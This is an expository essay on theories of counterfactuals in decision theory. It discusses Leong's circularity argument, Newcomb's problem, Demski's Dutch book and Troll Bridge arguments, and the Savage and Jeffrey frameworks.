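The choice of convention matters a great deal in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. There are four possible outcomes:

| The agent takes | Opaque box | Payoff | Probability, given what the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the opaque box | full | $1,000,000 | 0.99 |
| only the opaque box | empty | $0 | 0.01 |
| both boxes | full | $1,001,000 | 0.01 |
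| both boxes | empty | $1,000 | 0.99 |

Under an act-only convention, the agent changes its act and leaves the contents of the box alone, so taking both always gains $1,000.

Under a consistent-worlds convention, the agent groups the possible worlds by what it does in them and averages the payoffs in each group:

- only the opaque box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

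Leong usually assumes a perfect predictor for simplicity. Two of the four outcomes are then impossible, and requiring consistency is enough to settle the choice. With a 99% predictor, all four outcomes are possible, so the requirement excludes none of them. The $990,000 expected payoff for one-boxing comes from choosing to weight the worlds by how often the predictor is right about agents who act in each way, and an evidential decision theorist would use the same weights. The raw counterfactuals do not supply these weights.

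If conventions are tools, the agent should presumably use the one that pays more, but each convention comes out best by its own standard. If a thousand agents faced the problem, half using each convention, those using the consistent-worlds convention would leave with about $979,000 more on average. Calculating these averages doesn't require a counterfactual, but an agent deciding whether to switch wants to know what it would get if it did. Under the act-only convention, the box is already full or empty, so switching to the consistent-worlds convention loses $1,000. The same switch gains $979,000 when judged by the consistent-worlds convention.

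The disagreement disappears if the agent can switch before the predictor examines it. Switching at that point causes a different prediction, so even an agent using the act-only convention would switch. As Leong says, everyone agrees about what to do if you can commit in advance, so the dispute is about agents that never had the chance to.

### Accepting the circle

Leong made the general version of this argument in *The Nature of Counterfactuals*. He asked why agents don't construct crazy counterfactuals, such as one in which the world explodes if he publishes his post. The reason must be that agents who use them would do worse, not that the counterfactuals are ugly. But to say this, one has to imagine agents with different counterfactuals and compare how they do across a range of possible worlds that someone has to choose.

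If someone considered only two worlds possible, this one and one with unicorns and fountains of gold, we would judge by our own list of possible worlds that they would decide badly. Similarly, an agent that considers a set W of worlds possible judges by W, so it will conclude that agents who use W decide best, except in rare cases where the choice of worlds makes no difference.

Leong accepts this circle. He argues that if every justification eventually runs out, a circular one may not be so bad, and he cites an essay by Yudkowsky that defends such reasoning. He also borrows from Immanuel Kant, who held that people impose certain basic concepts on experience. Leong thinks the notion of possibility may be one of these concepts, since physicists imagine frictionless balls and mathematicians divide problems into cases. Unlike Kant, he allows evidence to change the starting point, as Einstein's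 physics changed beliefs about space and time.

A commenter asked what makes this particular circle acceptable, given that Leong does not accept every circular argument. Whatever makes it acceptable might provide all the justification by itself. The objection has force, because the believer in unicorns and fountains of gold also has a standard that confirms itself. Openness to evidence helps with some beliefs, since the believer can be wrong about what will happen tomorrow. It helps less in Newcomb's problem, where users of either convention can agree on every observation, including who leaves with more money, and still disagree about what any one agent should have done. Leong felt that he understood counterfactuals much better, but he could not say how to turn that understanding into a concrete theory.

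### The prize and the dissent

In January 2022, Leong offered $1,000 for the best post on the idea that people can understand counterfactuals only by using them. He rejected David Lewis's view that all possible worlds exist, and argued that counterfactuals must therefore be at least partly a human construction. If they are built into human thought, people can describe them only from within that way of thinking. If people adopted them as a useful system, justifying that choice involves imagining other systems and the circumstances in which each would be tested, and both steps already use counterfactuals.

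Leong anticipated the objection that a practice could make sense without counterfactuals even if justifying it requires them. He replied that a machine could shuffle symbols blindly, but nobody could describe what it does without statements like "if given this string, do that". This seems weaker than his argument about justification because, as Taylor told Demski, what a program returns on an input it never receives is an ordinary fact, and stating it involves no impossible world.

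Several commenters thought that Judea Pearl had already solved the problem. One of them argued that a clear enough recipe would show that there is no circularity. In this approach, a causal model is a short program with some random inputs, and supposing something means overwriting one line of the program. For example, suppose it rains on half of all days, the sprinkler comes on exactly when it does not rain, and either one wets the grass. If you overwrite the sprinkler line with "off", the grass is wet half the time. If you have seen the sprinkler on and want to know whether the grass would have been wet without it, you run the original and altered programs on the same random inputs and keep only the runs where the original sprinkler is on. The grass in the altered program is never wet in those runs, so the answer is no, and no step of the calculation requires the idea of a counterfactual.

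Leong replied that a method which doesn't mention counterfactuals may still depend on them, for example in the choice of variables. Someone must already understand the "if" to use "the number of apples we would find if we counted them" as a variable. His better reply was that the recipe doesn't solve Newcomb's problem. The commenter proposed a model in which being a one-boxer or a two-boxer determines both the prediction and the act. Leong called this precommitment. The commenter agreed that the model's diagram looked identical to one of precommitment, but still thought the model represented the problem faithfully.

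Pearl's method gives definite answers once someone supplies a model, so the commenters were right that the calculation is not circular. But a causal theorist's model of Newcomb's problem would have a separate line for the final act, while a functional theorist's would not. Choosing between the models means choosing between the act-only and consistent-worlds conventions.

### The winning reply

The prize went to *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, by tailcalled. It argues that people invent counterfactuals but not causality. The universe seems to have started in an orderly state and developed according to fixed laws. Its history is hard to explain in any other way, because almost no disorderly final state leads back to an orderly beginning if one runs the laws in reverse. Causality is this forward process, and a counterfactual is an altered copy of it that people make because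 it is convenient for answering questions.

tailcalled then tries to shrink the circle. Suppose you can choose which program to install in an AI, and two programs behave identically except that one follows causal decision theory in more of its decisions. That program will do better on average, because causal decision theory picks the actions with the best expected effects. Someone who accepts that the choice of program affects the world thus has a reason to install a program that reasons causally. Evolution reaches a similar result without imagining anything. Organisms with slightly different DNA live in the actual world, and those whose behaviour suits its causal structure leave more descendants. One can state this as a fact about which organisms become common, though the post concedes that a causal reading may let some of the circularity back in.

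The proof sketch makes three assumptions:

- the program affects the world only through its output;
- the program has unlimited time to calculate;
- its designer cares only about the consequences of installing it.

The post admits that none of these assumptions is realistic. The assumption about output matters most here, because it fails when a predictor can read the program, for example on a public website. The argument therefore supports the act-only convention only where nobody can read the agent's program. This excludes Newcomb's problem, where the two conventions give different advice. A commenter also objected that judging whether one decision theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory. Leong had cited a similar suggestion by Caspar Oesterheld.

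Leong had himself considered the view that the laws of the universe are real and counterfactuals are constructed on top of them, but he was undecided about whether the universe has laws or only regularities. He also saw no conflict between evolution and the circle, since evolution could have given people a concept that they can understand only from the inside. The evolutionary account explains where people's habits of counterfactual reasoning came from, but it gives less reason to trust those habits in cases involving accurate predictors, which few of our ancestors would have met.

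### Cheap questions and expensive ones

John Wentworth, another LessWrong author, gives a reason why people who invent their own counterfactuals should still end up with similar ones. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* discusses a 1,000-ohm resistor in two circuits. In one, a supply holds the voltage at 1 volt, and a current of 1 milliamp flows. In the other, a supply holds the current at 1 milliamp, and the voltage across the resistor is 1 volt. The measurements are identical, but an engineer would say that voltage causes current in the first circuit and current causes voltage in the second.

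The two supplies behave differently when someone swaps in a 2,000-ohm resistor. With the voltage supply, the voltage stays at 1 volt and the current falls to half a milliamp. With the current supply, the current stays at 1 milliamp and the voltage rises to 2 volts. An engineer who looked only at the original resistor could not tell which would happen.

People still decide which questions to ask, but some sets of questions can all be answered from the same small amount of information. With a few numbers about each component of a circuit, an engineer can answer any number of questions about voltages and currents. A set that mixed some voltage readings with the weights of the parts and the remainder when the number of protons in a wire is divided by three would need separate information for each kind of question. Wentworth calls the sets that need little information natural, and thinks that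 they lead to natural choices of model.

A reader objected that Wentworth grounds counterfactuals in what we *can* do to the circuit, which is another counterfactual unless somebody actually swaps the resistor. Wentworth agreed and concluded that counterfactuals belong to people's maps of the world. But a map has to fit the world to be useful for almost any goal, which limits how much counterfactuals can vary. Demski made a similar point to Leong, comparing counterfactuals to probabilities, which are subjective but must still be coherent.

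Nobody uses a decision theory built on fountains of gold because it would take too much effort to apply. Effort is not a reason to prefer either convention in Newcomb's problem, because both are easy to apply. The act-only convention requires only the $1,000 difference between the acts, and the consistent-worlds convention requires only the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

Wentworth's discussion of control systems is more relevant to the dispute. Turning the dial on a thermostat seems to make the room warmer, although the physical process is a loop in which the thermostat repeatedly measures the temperature and adjusts the heat. He suspects that causation can appear to run backward only when something in the system contains a model of the system, though he calls this idea very speculative. The predictor in Newcomb's problem contains a model of the agent, so the idea could explain why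 it is useful there to let an earlier prediction vary with a later choice. If the idea is right, an agent could at least use it to decide where to look for exceptions to the act-only convention.

### What the agent would have to be told

Leong's fullest later statement, *Decisions: Ontologically Shifting to Determinism* (December 2022), argues for consistent worlds, although he does not think the argument is conclusive. Holding the past fixed makes the alternatives easy to compare, because the agent faces the same situation in each. But Newcomb's problem already forces us to let part of the past vary, and nobody has found a good way to stop there, so we may as well let all of it vary. One agent then faces a full box and the other an empty one, so someone has to show that the comparison is fair.

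He proposes constructing one consistent universe for each option, checking that the universes are comparable, and choosing the option from the best one. He pictures an agent outside all the universes choosing between them. Since this agent has no past that a predictor could have examined, he thinks we can safely treat its choice as free. The agent takes one box in both the ordinary and the transparent versions of Newcomb's problem.

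Leong deliberately does not say how to construct the universes. In these examples, as he points out, the problem statement supplies the missing information, but a robot in the world has no problem statement. Telling the robot to use the most useful construction does not help either, because it would already need a construction to find out which is most useful. Leong extends the circularity to decisions because we can prefer one notion of a decision to another only if we already have one.

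He postponed counterfactual mugging to a later article, but his earlier method of erasure shows how much remains open. In each of these problems, the verdict depends on whether the agent erases what it has seen:

| Problem | If the agent keeps the observation | If it erases the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb, full box | only one action is possible | take one box |
| Counterfactual mugging, heads | refuse, saving $10 | pay, gaining $499,995 on average |
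| XOR blackmail, letter received | pay, losing $1,000 rather than $1,000,000 | refuse, since the letter does not affect the termites |

In each row the agent could defend either treatment as a useful construction. Someone who wants it to pay the mugger and refuse the termite predictor could tell it to always erase its observations, but an agent that forgets too much cannot work out a policy. A commenter on *Decisions* raised this problem for updateless agents generally. An agent that must forget less has to decide how much to forget, and that choice determines which less-informed version of itself it obeys.

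## Subjective counterfactuals with coherence constraints

Leong had no rule for choosing between useful constructions, because each convention for Newcomb's problem came out best by its own standard. Abram Demski agrees that counterfactuals are subjective, but he looks for rules that would show some of an agent's counterfactuals to be irrational. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) presents this view, part of which Demski credits to a colleague, Sam Eisenstat.

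His model is probability theory, which made progress by letting each person choose their own degree of belief in, say, rain tomorrow, and asking only how one person's beliefs must fit together. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.3, for example, must give dry weather 0.7. Nobody could have invented the axioms of probability by first finding the correct degree of belief in rain.

A standard defence of such rules is that an agent who breaks them will accept every bet in a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Someone who assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays, so they lose 20 cents whether or not it rains.

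Demski wants a similar theory of counterfactuals. Two agents could rationally disagree about what would have happened under an action that neither took, and nobody would have to say which laws of logic fail when we suppose that a program returns something it doesn't. The remaining work is to find the constraints.

### The permissive version

Demski starts with the weakest constraints he can think of. He calls the result "permissive CDT", using "causal decision theory" for any theory that ranks actions by counterfactuals, whether or not they follow physical causes. It has one main axiom. If C(A|B) means "if B were the case, A would be the case", then

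C(A|B) & B → A.

In words, supposing what is actually true must yield what is actually true. Demski had illustrated this with arithmetic in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018). Supposing that 2 + 2 = 3 might lead to a strange alternative mathematics, but supposing that 2 + 2 = 4 must lead to the mathematics we know.

The axiom lets an agent test its counterfactuals. If it believes that taking the ten-dollar bill would yield nothing, it can take the bill and find out. Demski doesn't want to force agents to experiment at random, because an agent that eventually tries everything will press a button that destroys the world. The permissive agent experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. It also doesn't need to play chicken with the universe, since its counterfactual for an action stays defined even when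 it is certain it won't take that action.

But the axiom constrains only what the agent believes about the action it takes. Demski shows how little this is with a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, in which the small box holds $1, the big box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. The agent is a logical inductor, so its beliefs are prices in a market among traders. Some traders accept a physical hypothesis, which holds the contents of the box fixed, and others a logical one, on which the contents go with the act. If p is the agent's probability that it will take only the big box, the traders expect these payoffs:

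| Hypothesis | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 10p | 1 + 10p |
| Logical | 10 | 1 |

When the agent is sure of taking both boxes, p is 0 and both hypotheses predict the $1 it gets, so it learns nothing. If it is undecided and p is one half, the physical traders expect $5 from one box and $6 from both. If it then takes one box, it gets $10, as the logical traders predicted.

Demski thinks the logical traders may not grow rich from this, because the market also has to price what the agent would have received from taking both boxes. Once the agent has seen itself take one box, the physical traders conclude that the big box was full all along and that both boxes would have brought $11. If they dominate the market, the price moves to $11. The logical traders had bet on $1, and no observation will ever prove them right, because nobody sees the payoff of the action not taken. So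 the agent may go on believing forever that it should take both boxes.

One commenter suspected that the price of the untaken option could stay the same, in which case the logical traders would win overall. Demski replied that the price should move, but said that he had tried only to show that the physical hypothesis would lose out, and had failed. Eisenstat at one point defended the stubborn agent, arguing that it might reasonably think the predictor rewards it for taking one box only when it does so as an experiment. No experiment could refute that belief. Demski replied that a rule protecting the physical hypothesis in this way could also stop an agent from learning by trial to take the ten-dollar bill.

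### A guaranteed loss in Newcomb's problem

Demski's main objection to the permissive version is that a bookmaker can exploit it. *Dutch-Booking CDT* contains an early form of the argument, and he published a more rigorous one in October 2020. The argument applies to any agent whose counterfactual expectation for some action differs from its conditional expectation, the payoff it expects given that it takes the action.

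When the agent bets on its future, it uses its ordinary beliefs and so values a bet about an action by its conditional expectation, but when it chooses, it uses its counterfactuals. If an undecided agent that accepts the physical hypothesis faces the small Newcomb's problem, the bookmaker can proceed as follows.

1. The agent's counterfactual expectation for taking both boxes is $6. Its conditional expectation is $1, because it knows that the predictor is perfect.
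2. Before the choice, the bookmaker offers a ticket for 20 cents. If the agent takes both boxes, the ticket pays $6 minus whatever was in them. If the agent takes one box, the ticket pays nothing.
3. The agent expects that if it takes both boxes they will hold $1, so the ticket will pay $5. It thinks there is a half chance of this, which makes the ticket worth $2.50. It buys.
4. During the choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 10 cents. If the agent considers taking both boxes, it now expects them to hold $6, so the ticket would pay nothing. If it considers taking one, the ticket pays nothing anyway. Either way it prefers the 10 cents, and it sells.

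The agent is 10 cents poorer whatever it does with the boxes. The bookmaker didn't need to predict the choice and knew nothing that the agent didn't know. If the agent expected $1 from both boxes by either calculation, it would value the ticket equally at both times, and the trick would fail.

Demski concludes that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, but this does not always lead to taking one box. He thinks an evidential agent sees a correlation between its act and a prediction only if the predictor knows something about the act that the agent doesn't. He therefore expects the agent to take both boxes against a fairly good predictor who knows no more than it does. Schwarz notes in *A dutch book against CDT?* that some philosophers hold that a deliberating agent should not treat its acts as evidence about the past. If they are right, counterfactual and conditional expectations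 agree on the physical values, and the bookmaker has nothing to exploit.

The argument assumes that the agent gives the action positive probability just before deciding, that buying the ticket does not change how likely the action is, and that the agent does not think buying it will cause something terrible. Demski regards the two assumptions about buying as normal for Dutch books, which always add bets to a situation without disturbing it. Smaller stakes make these assumptions more plausible.

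The assumption about probability matters most. In the small Newcomb's problem, the highest price the agent would pay for the ticket is 10p(1 − p) dollars, which is $2.50 when p is one half, about 10 cents when p is 1%, and nothing when p is 0. A difference between the two expectations therefore costs the agent less as the action's probability approaches 0, and nothing if the agent is sure not to take the action. So the Dutch book doesn't constrain the beliefs about Y of the robot in the realist's puzzle, which had already computed what it would do.

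### How much the bets prove

A defender of causal decision theory can use this gap by arguing that an agent that knows its own beliefs and rule should be able to work out its choice, and will then give every other action a probability of zero. Demski answers that real agents usually don't know for certain what they will do. He adds that philosophers treat a decision theory as advice for any agent, including one that doesn't follow it, and that causal decision theory's advice here is to accept a sure loss.

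He relied on the same distinction against a commenter who asked where the agent's uncertainty comes from. Suppose a random mechanism occasionally makes the agent do something other than what it chose. The agent sells the ticket as part of the action it intends, and the ticket would have paid nothing in that case anyway. If the mechanism makes it take the other action, it may still hold the ticket and collect. Demski conceded that this agent avoids a certain loss, but held that causal decision theory still gives it bad advice. That is weaker than the original complaint that an agent following the theory would lose money.

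Another reader thought that causal decision theory governs choices, not beliefs, so the agent never really believes that both boxes will yield $6. The bookmaker's trick still works, because selling the ticket is part of the choice, and a causal agent uses the $6 figure to evaluate its choices. Demski also rejected the suggestion that the agent learns something between buying and selling. Nothing new happens in between, and even if the agent did learn something, nobody should buy a ticket that they will want to sell at a loss whatever they learn.

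Philosophers have found related results. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a single choice in which causal decision theory leads to an expected loss, and extend it to a Dutch book spread over time. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) concerns Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about how confident someone should be about a coin toss that determines how many times she wakes, with no memory of earlier wakings. Together with an earlier result, it gives a Dutch book against a causal decision theorist whichever of the two usual answers she gives. The paper attributes this to causal decision theory letting outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible influence the choice. In the small Newcomb's problem, $11 is such an outcome.

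Demski's own example of a loss from a single choice is matching pennies against an opponent who sees the agent's move first. The agent gets 0 whichever side it picks, and would have got 1 by picking the other. A causal agent picks whichever side it least expects itself to pick, so it becomes unpredictable to itself and comes to expect 1/2 from each side, though it always receives 0. If it can also sit out and receive 1/4, it keeps playing because it expects 1/2. Demski takes this to violate a rule that nobody should be able to systematically correct a learning agent's counterfactuals. Eisenstat tended to call such games unfair.

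Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, doubts that we can learn much about decision theories from how much money they make. He says that for almost any two theories, each does better than the other in some cases, and he describes a multi-stage choice in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory. This weakens arguments that choose a theory by its winnings. Demski's conclusion is narrower, since he requires only that an agent's two expectations agree, but he too has to explain why the kind of loss he relies on matters more than others.

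He had raised this difficulty himself in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, posted in January 2019. He pointed out that the Dutch book is really an objection to dynamic inconsistency, because the agent wants the ticket at one time and not at another. Evidential agents are dynamically inconsistent too, as their behaviour in counterfactual mugging shows. He asked why one should single out a type of inconsistency that only causal agents display, and thought the objection pointed more directly to updateless decision theory.

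### Supposing an act as learning it

If counterfactual expectations must equal conditional ones, the simplest approach is to compute the counterfactual ones from the conditional ones. Demski calls this the inferential theory. To consider an action, the agent temporarily adds "I take this action" to what it knows and sees what follows. An agent that uses probabilities updates on this statement, while one that uses proofs adds it as an axiom. Demski considers this the core idea behind evidential decision theory.

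Taylor's counterfactual nonrealism, which claims that there is no fact about what would have happened, sounds to him much like the subjective theory. But she combines it with the inferential theory, since her agent asks what its beliefs imply if it acts. He was surprised that she saw the two theories as so close, because he thinks they start from very different intuitions. One can accept that counterfactuals are subjective without computing them by inference from the agent's beliefs.

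Demski rejects the inferential theory because of Troll Bridge, a problem based on Eisenstat's results. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay put, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the version with proofs, crossing for a dumb reason means crossing when the agent's logic is inconsistent. An agent that trusts its logic should cross. Yet it can reason as follows.

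1. Suppose that "crossing gives −10" has a proof, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved a payoff for crossing at least as good as staying. So it has also proved that crossing gives 0 or 10.
3. Since the agent does cross, its logic has assigned one event two different payoffs and is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and crossing gives −10.
4. So if "crossing gives −10" has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem it has a proof, and the agent stays.

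Demski would not object to an agent that refused to cross because it seriously doubted its logic. But in Troll Bridge, the agent refuses no matter how confident it was at first, although it could cross safely. A commenter thought the mistake was the supposition at step 1, which seems to assume that arithmetic is broken. Demski answered that a proof may suppose anything, and that the strange part is Löb's theorem, which turns a conclusion reached under a supposition into one that holds without it.

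The inferential theory fails at step 2, which assumes that an agent with a proof of "crossing gives −10" must rate crossing as bad, and so could cross only if it had a contradictory proof. This holds for an inferential agent, because adding "I cross" to "crossing gives −10" yields −10. An agent with separate counterfactuals need not reason this way.

### Agreement in fact, difference under a hypothesis

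The Dutch book argument requires counterfactual and conditional expectations to be equal, which seems to conflict with Troll Bridge's requirement that they be able to differ. Demski proposes that they should be equal in every situation the agent really faces, but may differ inside a hypothesis the agent considers while reasoning.

He gives a simple example, an agent whose counterfactual expectation is 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, whatever it proves. Suppose again that "crossing gives −10" has a proof. The expectations then look like this:

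| Expected payoff of crossing | Supposing that "crossing gives −10" has a proof | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −10 | 10 |
| Counterfactual | 10 | 10 |

The agent acts on its counterfactuals, so it crosses even if we suppose there is a proof that crossing gives −10. Because it has a sensible reason to cross, its crossing doesn't imply that the logic is inconsistent. The troll may well leave the bridge alone, and the agent gets 10. So nobody can show that crossing would give −10 if there were a proof that it did, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Since there is then no proof that crossing gives −10, the conditional expectation of crossing can also be 10. The situation in the left-hand column never arises, so a bookmaker never meets an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ.

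Demski considers a troll that blows up the bridge for anyone whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. He thinks this would spoil the problem, because the troll would be punishing everyone who decides differently from an evidential agent. Evidential agents don't cross, so nobody should, and not crossing no longer seems like a mistake. He also rejects having the agent respond less strictly to proofs. Looser reasoning can happen to block the argument, but the agent could improve its beliefs by reasoning more strictly, and would then make worse decisions.

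The example shows that the two demands are compatible. It doesn't explain why an agent would have the right counterfactuals, since Demski simply gave it an expectation of 10. A commenter objected that believing in the 10 irrevocably was not a reasonable way for an agent to think about the bridge. Demski agrees that the match between the two expectations cannot remain a coincidence.

### The restrictive version

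Demski favours restrictive counterfactual decision theory, which adds enough constraints to the permissive version to make the counterfactuals an agent eventually learns match the conditional expectations it eventually learns. The constraints must not force the two to be equal at every moment and, above all, must not force the agent's counterfactuals to follow from its proofs. He has not found constraints that meet these requirements, but he describes two places to look.

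Two possible constraints on subjective counterfactuals are further axioms for C(A|B) and a new kind of conditional bet. An ordinary conditional bet that crossing the bridge will give 10 combines a bet on "I cross and get 10" with a hedge that returns the stake if the agent doesn't cross. A proof that crossing gives −10 makes "I cross and get 10" worthless, so the market's conditional expectation for crossing falls sharply even before the agent acts. Demski would replace the combination with a single indivisible contract that pays if the agent crosses and gets 10, and returns the stake if it doesn't cross. Traders who bet against crossing because of a proof would then profit only if the agent crosses and the bridge blows up.

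In the repeated Newcomb's problem, the same contracts would protect the logical traders. When the agent takes one box, they get back their bets on the payoff of taking both, and they keep their winnings from predicting $10. They should come to dominate the market, and the agent should learn to take one box.

Demski admits that the contract sounds like a huge hack. It would also commit him to rejecting the usual formula for conditional probability even where it gives a definite answer, whereas philosophers who take conditional probability as basic generally keep the formula wherever it doesn't divide by zero. Since the market refunds bets whose condition is false, the agent would probably still need to play chicken to stop actions from reaching a probability of zero. He thinks this is safe in Troll Bridge because an agent that crosses might have done so either by playing chicken or because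 crossing looked good, and the second is a good reason.

Demski's hope that the two expectations will converge depends on the agent's curiosity. If its counterfactuals consistently imply that crossing is bad while its conditional expectations imply otherwise, it has a strong reason to cross once and see. A patient agent would keep testing until the disagreement disappeared, unless it feared a disaster. In that case it would not test, and Demski accepts that its counterfactuals might stay wrong for ever.

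The same critic argued that separating counterfactuals from proofs only moves the problem. Let X be whatever system the agent uses for counterfactual reasoning, and let the troll blow up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X allows the same kinds of inference as ordinary logic, one can repeat the four steps inside X, and the agent again refuses to cross. X must lack some rule of ordinary logic to avoid this. But then, the critic asked, why not give the agent a logic without that rule and drop the second system?

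Demski accepted that the argument works unless X is extremely weak, but said that this weakness fits the subjective theory, in which counterfactuals may violate logic. He was seriously concerned that an agent without an explicit logic might come to believe a logic-like system and fall into the same trap. An agent whose market gives too much money to the wrong traders at the start could still refuse to cross. His definition of a rational agent was only meant to permit crossing, and he had no rule under which refusing would be irrational.

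The critic pressed the point with an agent that believes from the outset that crossing gives −10 and never tests it. According to the critic, that agent is right too, since the bridge would blow up if it crossed. If both agents are rational, the theory permits the right answer to Troll Bridge but doesn't recommend it. Probability theory has a similar limit, since two people can coherently hold opposite beliefs about rain, but one of them eventually learns from the weather that they were wrong. An agent that avoids the bridge gets no such correction unless it crosses out of curiosity, and Demski has yet to prove the learning results needed to show when that happens.

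### What he leaves unproved or to another theory

Demski estimated in 2021 that the problem of counterfactuals was mostly settled, apart from the mathematics, though he was less confident than usual because he hadn't worked out a detailed theory. The missing results include some about learning. He wants to show that a restrictive agent learns the consequences of its actions if its environment contains no irreversible traps and gives it enough feedback on its performance. For the permissive version, he would also have to exclude environments like Newcomb's problem, where the payoff of an action depends on which action the agent takes and experiments cannot distinguish the competing hypotheses.

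The other group concerns self-trust, which researchers study under the name "tiling". An agent that could rewrite its own program should want to keep its way of making decisions. A permissive agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should want to rewrite itself, because it would do better as an agent that takes one box. Demski strongly suspects that a restrictive agent would not want to, and he wanted a proof as evidence in its favour. Commenters later asked whether anybody had tried the mathematics. One commenter offered their own theory, under which an agent crosses the bridge and cooperates with its twin, but said they had no results on learning or tiling for it either.

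The theory also doesn't solve several standard problems, because the agent updates on what it sees. After the coin lands heads in counterfactual mugging, both its expectations for paying are a loss of $10, so they are equal and the agent refuses. Demski assigns this case, the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and XOR blackmail to a separate problem he calls logical updatelessness.

XOR blackmail shows how weak a constraint agreement can be, since two equally coherent agents can do opposite things. A causal agent refuses to pay the termite predictor and expects that refusing makes no difference to whether there are termites. An evidential agent pays and expects to find no termites. In *A Rationality Condition*, Demski observes that each agent is right about the action it takes. Since neither takes the other action, no observation contradicts its beliefs about that action, and no bookmaker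 can profit from them. In 2021 he listed the restrictive theory's verdict on this problem as an open question.

### Whether updatelessness separates from counterfactuals

Assigning these cases to another theory assumes that one can find the right counterfactuals first and deal with updatelessness afterwards. Demski had argued against this division two years earlier, in *CDT=EDT=UDT*. He had changed his mind because of the transparent Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. An agent that sees a full box knows that it will take only that box, so taking both has a probability of zero, and none of his arguments for equating the two expectations apply to that action.

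Demski proposed instead that the agent should doubt what it sees. The predictor finds out what the agent would do by simulating it in front of a full box, so an agent that sees a full box might be the simulated one. It can then be uncertain about its own action and even about whether the money is real. Demski built on Taylor's framework for agents without memory, in which causal and evidential agents that account for such doubts behave much like updateless ones. The match is inexact, as Demski acknowledged after Wei Dai corrected him.

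Demski also saw a new source of evidence about actions not taken. An agent can run its own program on the observation "full box" to learn what it would do. If the answer is "take both", the agent can then observe that the box it actually meets is empty. Because the counterfactual action has visible effects, an agent might learn what it leads to. Demski could not turn this idea into a working algorithm.

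In a note now at the top of the post, he withdraws his support for its particular direction, though he still endorses most of its specific observations and would be excited if somebody made something like it work. He doesn't say there which part failed. The post's observations include the argument that updatelessness cannot be split off. If he still accepts that argument, the division of labour in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* needs a defence that he didn't give.

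Demski's later work focuses on self-trust. *Seeking Collaborators* invited people to join a project in early 2025 to develop decision theories inspired by updateless decision theory and prove tiling theorems for them. His *Understanding Trust* presents a formalism for such theorems that avoids explicitly treating time or causality. The setup of each problem determines whether an agent's changes to itself can affect only the future. The formalism therefore does not require first settling which counterfactuals are rational.

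In a more recent essay, Demski defends much of the updateless view against causal and evidential decision theory. He defines a decision problem as a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a payoff, and he judges a procedure by its average payoff across the problems it can be put into. By this standard, an agent should pay in counterfactual mugging. He takes no side on whether an agent needs counterfactuals in addition to probabilities and preferences. But he considers it a defect of one form of evidential decision theory that an agent can forever avoid a good action because it started out certain that it wouldn't take it.

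He describes this newer view as not thoroughly subjectivist, because each problem comes with objective probabilities that the agent's beliefs ought to match. He also thinks the view has a serious drawback. An updateless agent must judge policies from some starting beliefs, and nobody has settled what those should be for a real agent, or which mathematical truths they should include.

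## Judging only the actions the agent thinks possible

Demski wants an agent to have an expectation for every action, including actions it is certain it will not take. In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein argue instead that an agent who is part of the world she reasons about should not have to evaluate anything she thinks is impossible.

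They set two requirements for a model of such an agent. Richness requires the model to include every proposition she can consider, even ones about herself, such as "I will take the ten". Austerity requires it to include only events that she regards as genuinely possible. Both requirements concern her own view of the world, which may be wrong. Herrmann developed them in his dissertation, *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023), where he lets the agent believe in gods and magic. But the model must leave out anything she is certain is not the case.

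### Savage's acts

Economists mostly use a framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, list its parts as a set of possible states of the world, a set of consequences, a set of acts, which are functions from states to consequences, and the agent's preferences among those acts. Savage proved that if the preferences obey certain postulates, the agent ranks acts as though she had a probability P for each state s and a utility u for each consequence, and valued each act f at

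EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)).

His proof requires her to rank every possible act, where an act is any function from states to consequences. Ten states and ten consequences give ten billion acts, and many of them are absurd. If she is uncertain whether it will rain tomorrow and cares about nuclear war, she must rank an act that brings war if it rains and peace if it doesn't. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that she could take such an act seriously only by changing her views about what causes war and weather. Her ranking would then no longer reveal the beliefs she started with.

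Savage's framework therefore fails austerity. It also fails richness, because acts and states are separate kinds of object and the agent assigns no probability to "I will take the ten". One commenter replied that the framework can satisfy richness if one stretches the definitions of "state" and "act".

Leaving out these probabilities helps in the five-and-ten problem. Savage's agent compares a function that yields $5 with one that yields $10, regardless of what she expects to do. She can therefore be certain of taking the $5 and still have an estimate for the $10. But someone has to give her the two functions, and Demski and Garrabrant complained that an agent inside the world has nobody to do this.

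### Acts as propositions

Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed an alternative in the 1960s. It has only one kind of object, propositions. "It will rain" and "I will take the ten" are both propositions, and so is anything one can build from them with "not", "and" and "or". The agent has a probability P(A) for each proposition A, and a desirability

U(A) = v(A) / P(A),

where v(A) adds up the value of the worlds in which A is true, weighting each by its probability. If S₁, S₂ and so on are mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case, the desirability also equals

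U(A) = Σ U(A & Sᵢ) × P(Sᵢ | A).

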